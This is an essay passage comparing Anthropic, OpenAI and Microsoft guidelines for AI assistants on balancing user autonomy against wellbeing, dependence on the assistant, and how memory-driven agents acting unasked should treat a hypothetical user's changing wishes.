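Anthropic's clauses on autonomy and flourishing conflict whenever a user wants something that is bad for her. If an activity is legal and dangerous only to the user, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally to err on the side of autonomy. So Claude could tell Mara that it worries about her moving somewhere she knows nobody, and then help her prepare for the move.

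Reliance is a harder case. The constitution's example of acceptable reliance is someone who asks for code and has no interest in learning to write it. The Mara who relies on her assistant would, on reflection, also endorse her reliance, and she rates it 10, while her present self would reflect just as carefully and rate it 2. If Claude goes by the judgment of whichever Mara exists at the time, the clause forbids drawing her into reliance but treats that reliance as acceptable once it has developed.

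Askell and colleagues partly guard against this. They treat reliance differently if a person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest. They also say that Claude should give emotional support to someone who seeks it, while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. If a woman is delighted with her dependence, however, Claude can infer that it is bad for her only by using some standard other than her approval, such as a list of goods that includes friendship.

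OpenAI's rules address the later self more explicitly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises both a model that optimises for immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so risks paternalism. In the passage's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. GPT, as the document calls the model, can point this out and help her think, but the decision remains hers.

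This approach considers what the user's future self would think but leaves the decision to the present one. It works well for the email because the woman who regrets it in the morning has the same values as when she wrote it. With Mara, the assistant would have to decide whether telling her how happy she would be after moving gives her relevant information or starts to sell her on the move. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples, which seem to include the email, have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

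Two of OpenAI's values also conflict for the Mara who relies on the assistant. When she asks it to choose her holiday and answer her sister's messages, faithfulness to her intent favours doing so, while human agency favours helping her do it herself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the new guidance on supporting agency as a set of defaults. Users can generally override defaults, so Mara could presumably switch this one off, although by then she is the person it was meant to protect. The emphasis has changed since OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the company aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool, as far as was safe and feasible. A person can have a great deal of that autonomy and still gradually lose the ability to decide anything without help.

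Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Such a rule protects a user who wants to stop her assistant, but it doesn't change anything for the Mara who relies on hers, because she doesn't want to stop it.

Written rules also describe only how a model is meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes, and Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may not always match its constitution.

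### Agents that act without being asked

Most of these rules assume that the user has made a request, which shows what her present self wants. A personal agent with memory may act without a request, and it then has to rely on what it remembers. Its records describe her past self, so an agent that serves them faithfully comes close to the initial-reward objective, with the same risk of lock-in. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the success of delegated tasks depends on the assistant's picture of the user's values, even after her values have changed.

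OpenAI's new section on context partly addresses this. As Mowshowitz summarises it, GPT should use a person's history to adapt its help, but should not generalise too far from it or let it override the details of a request. When the agent acts unasked, it has no request to correct what it remembers about her. GPT should also check with the user if she might not endorse a request on reflection, or when an opportunity comes up that she might want. An agent that handles dozens of small matters a day can't ask her about all of them, so it has to judge which ones might affect who she becomes.

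Suppose that Mara's lease renews every May unless someone gives notice, and that her agent looks after her paperwork. If the agent lets the lease renew, she will probably spend another year in her home town, and if it gives notice, it pushes her towards leaving. It has no neutral option, because doing nothing renews the lease. The agent can ask her, but it also chooses when to ask, and her answer may depend on whether she has just had a row with her landlord or her sister has just had a baby. Asking her well before the deadline, and again if her answer seems to come from a bad week, is still better than deciding for her, because her present self then makes the choice and has time to change her mind.
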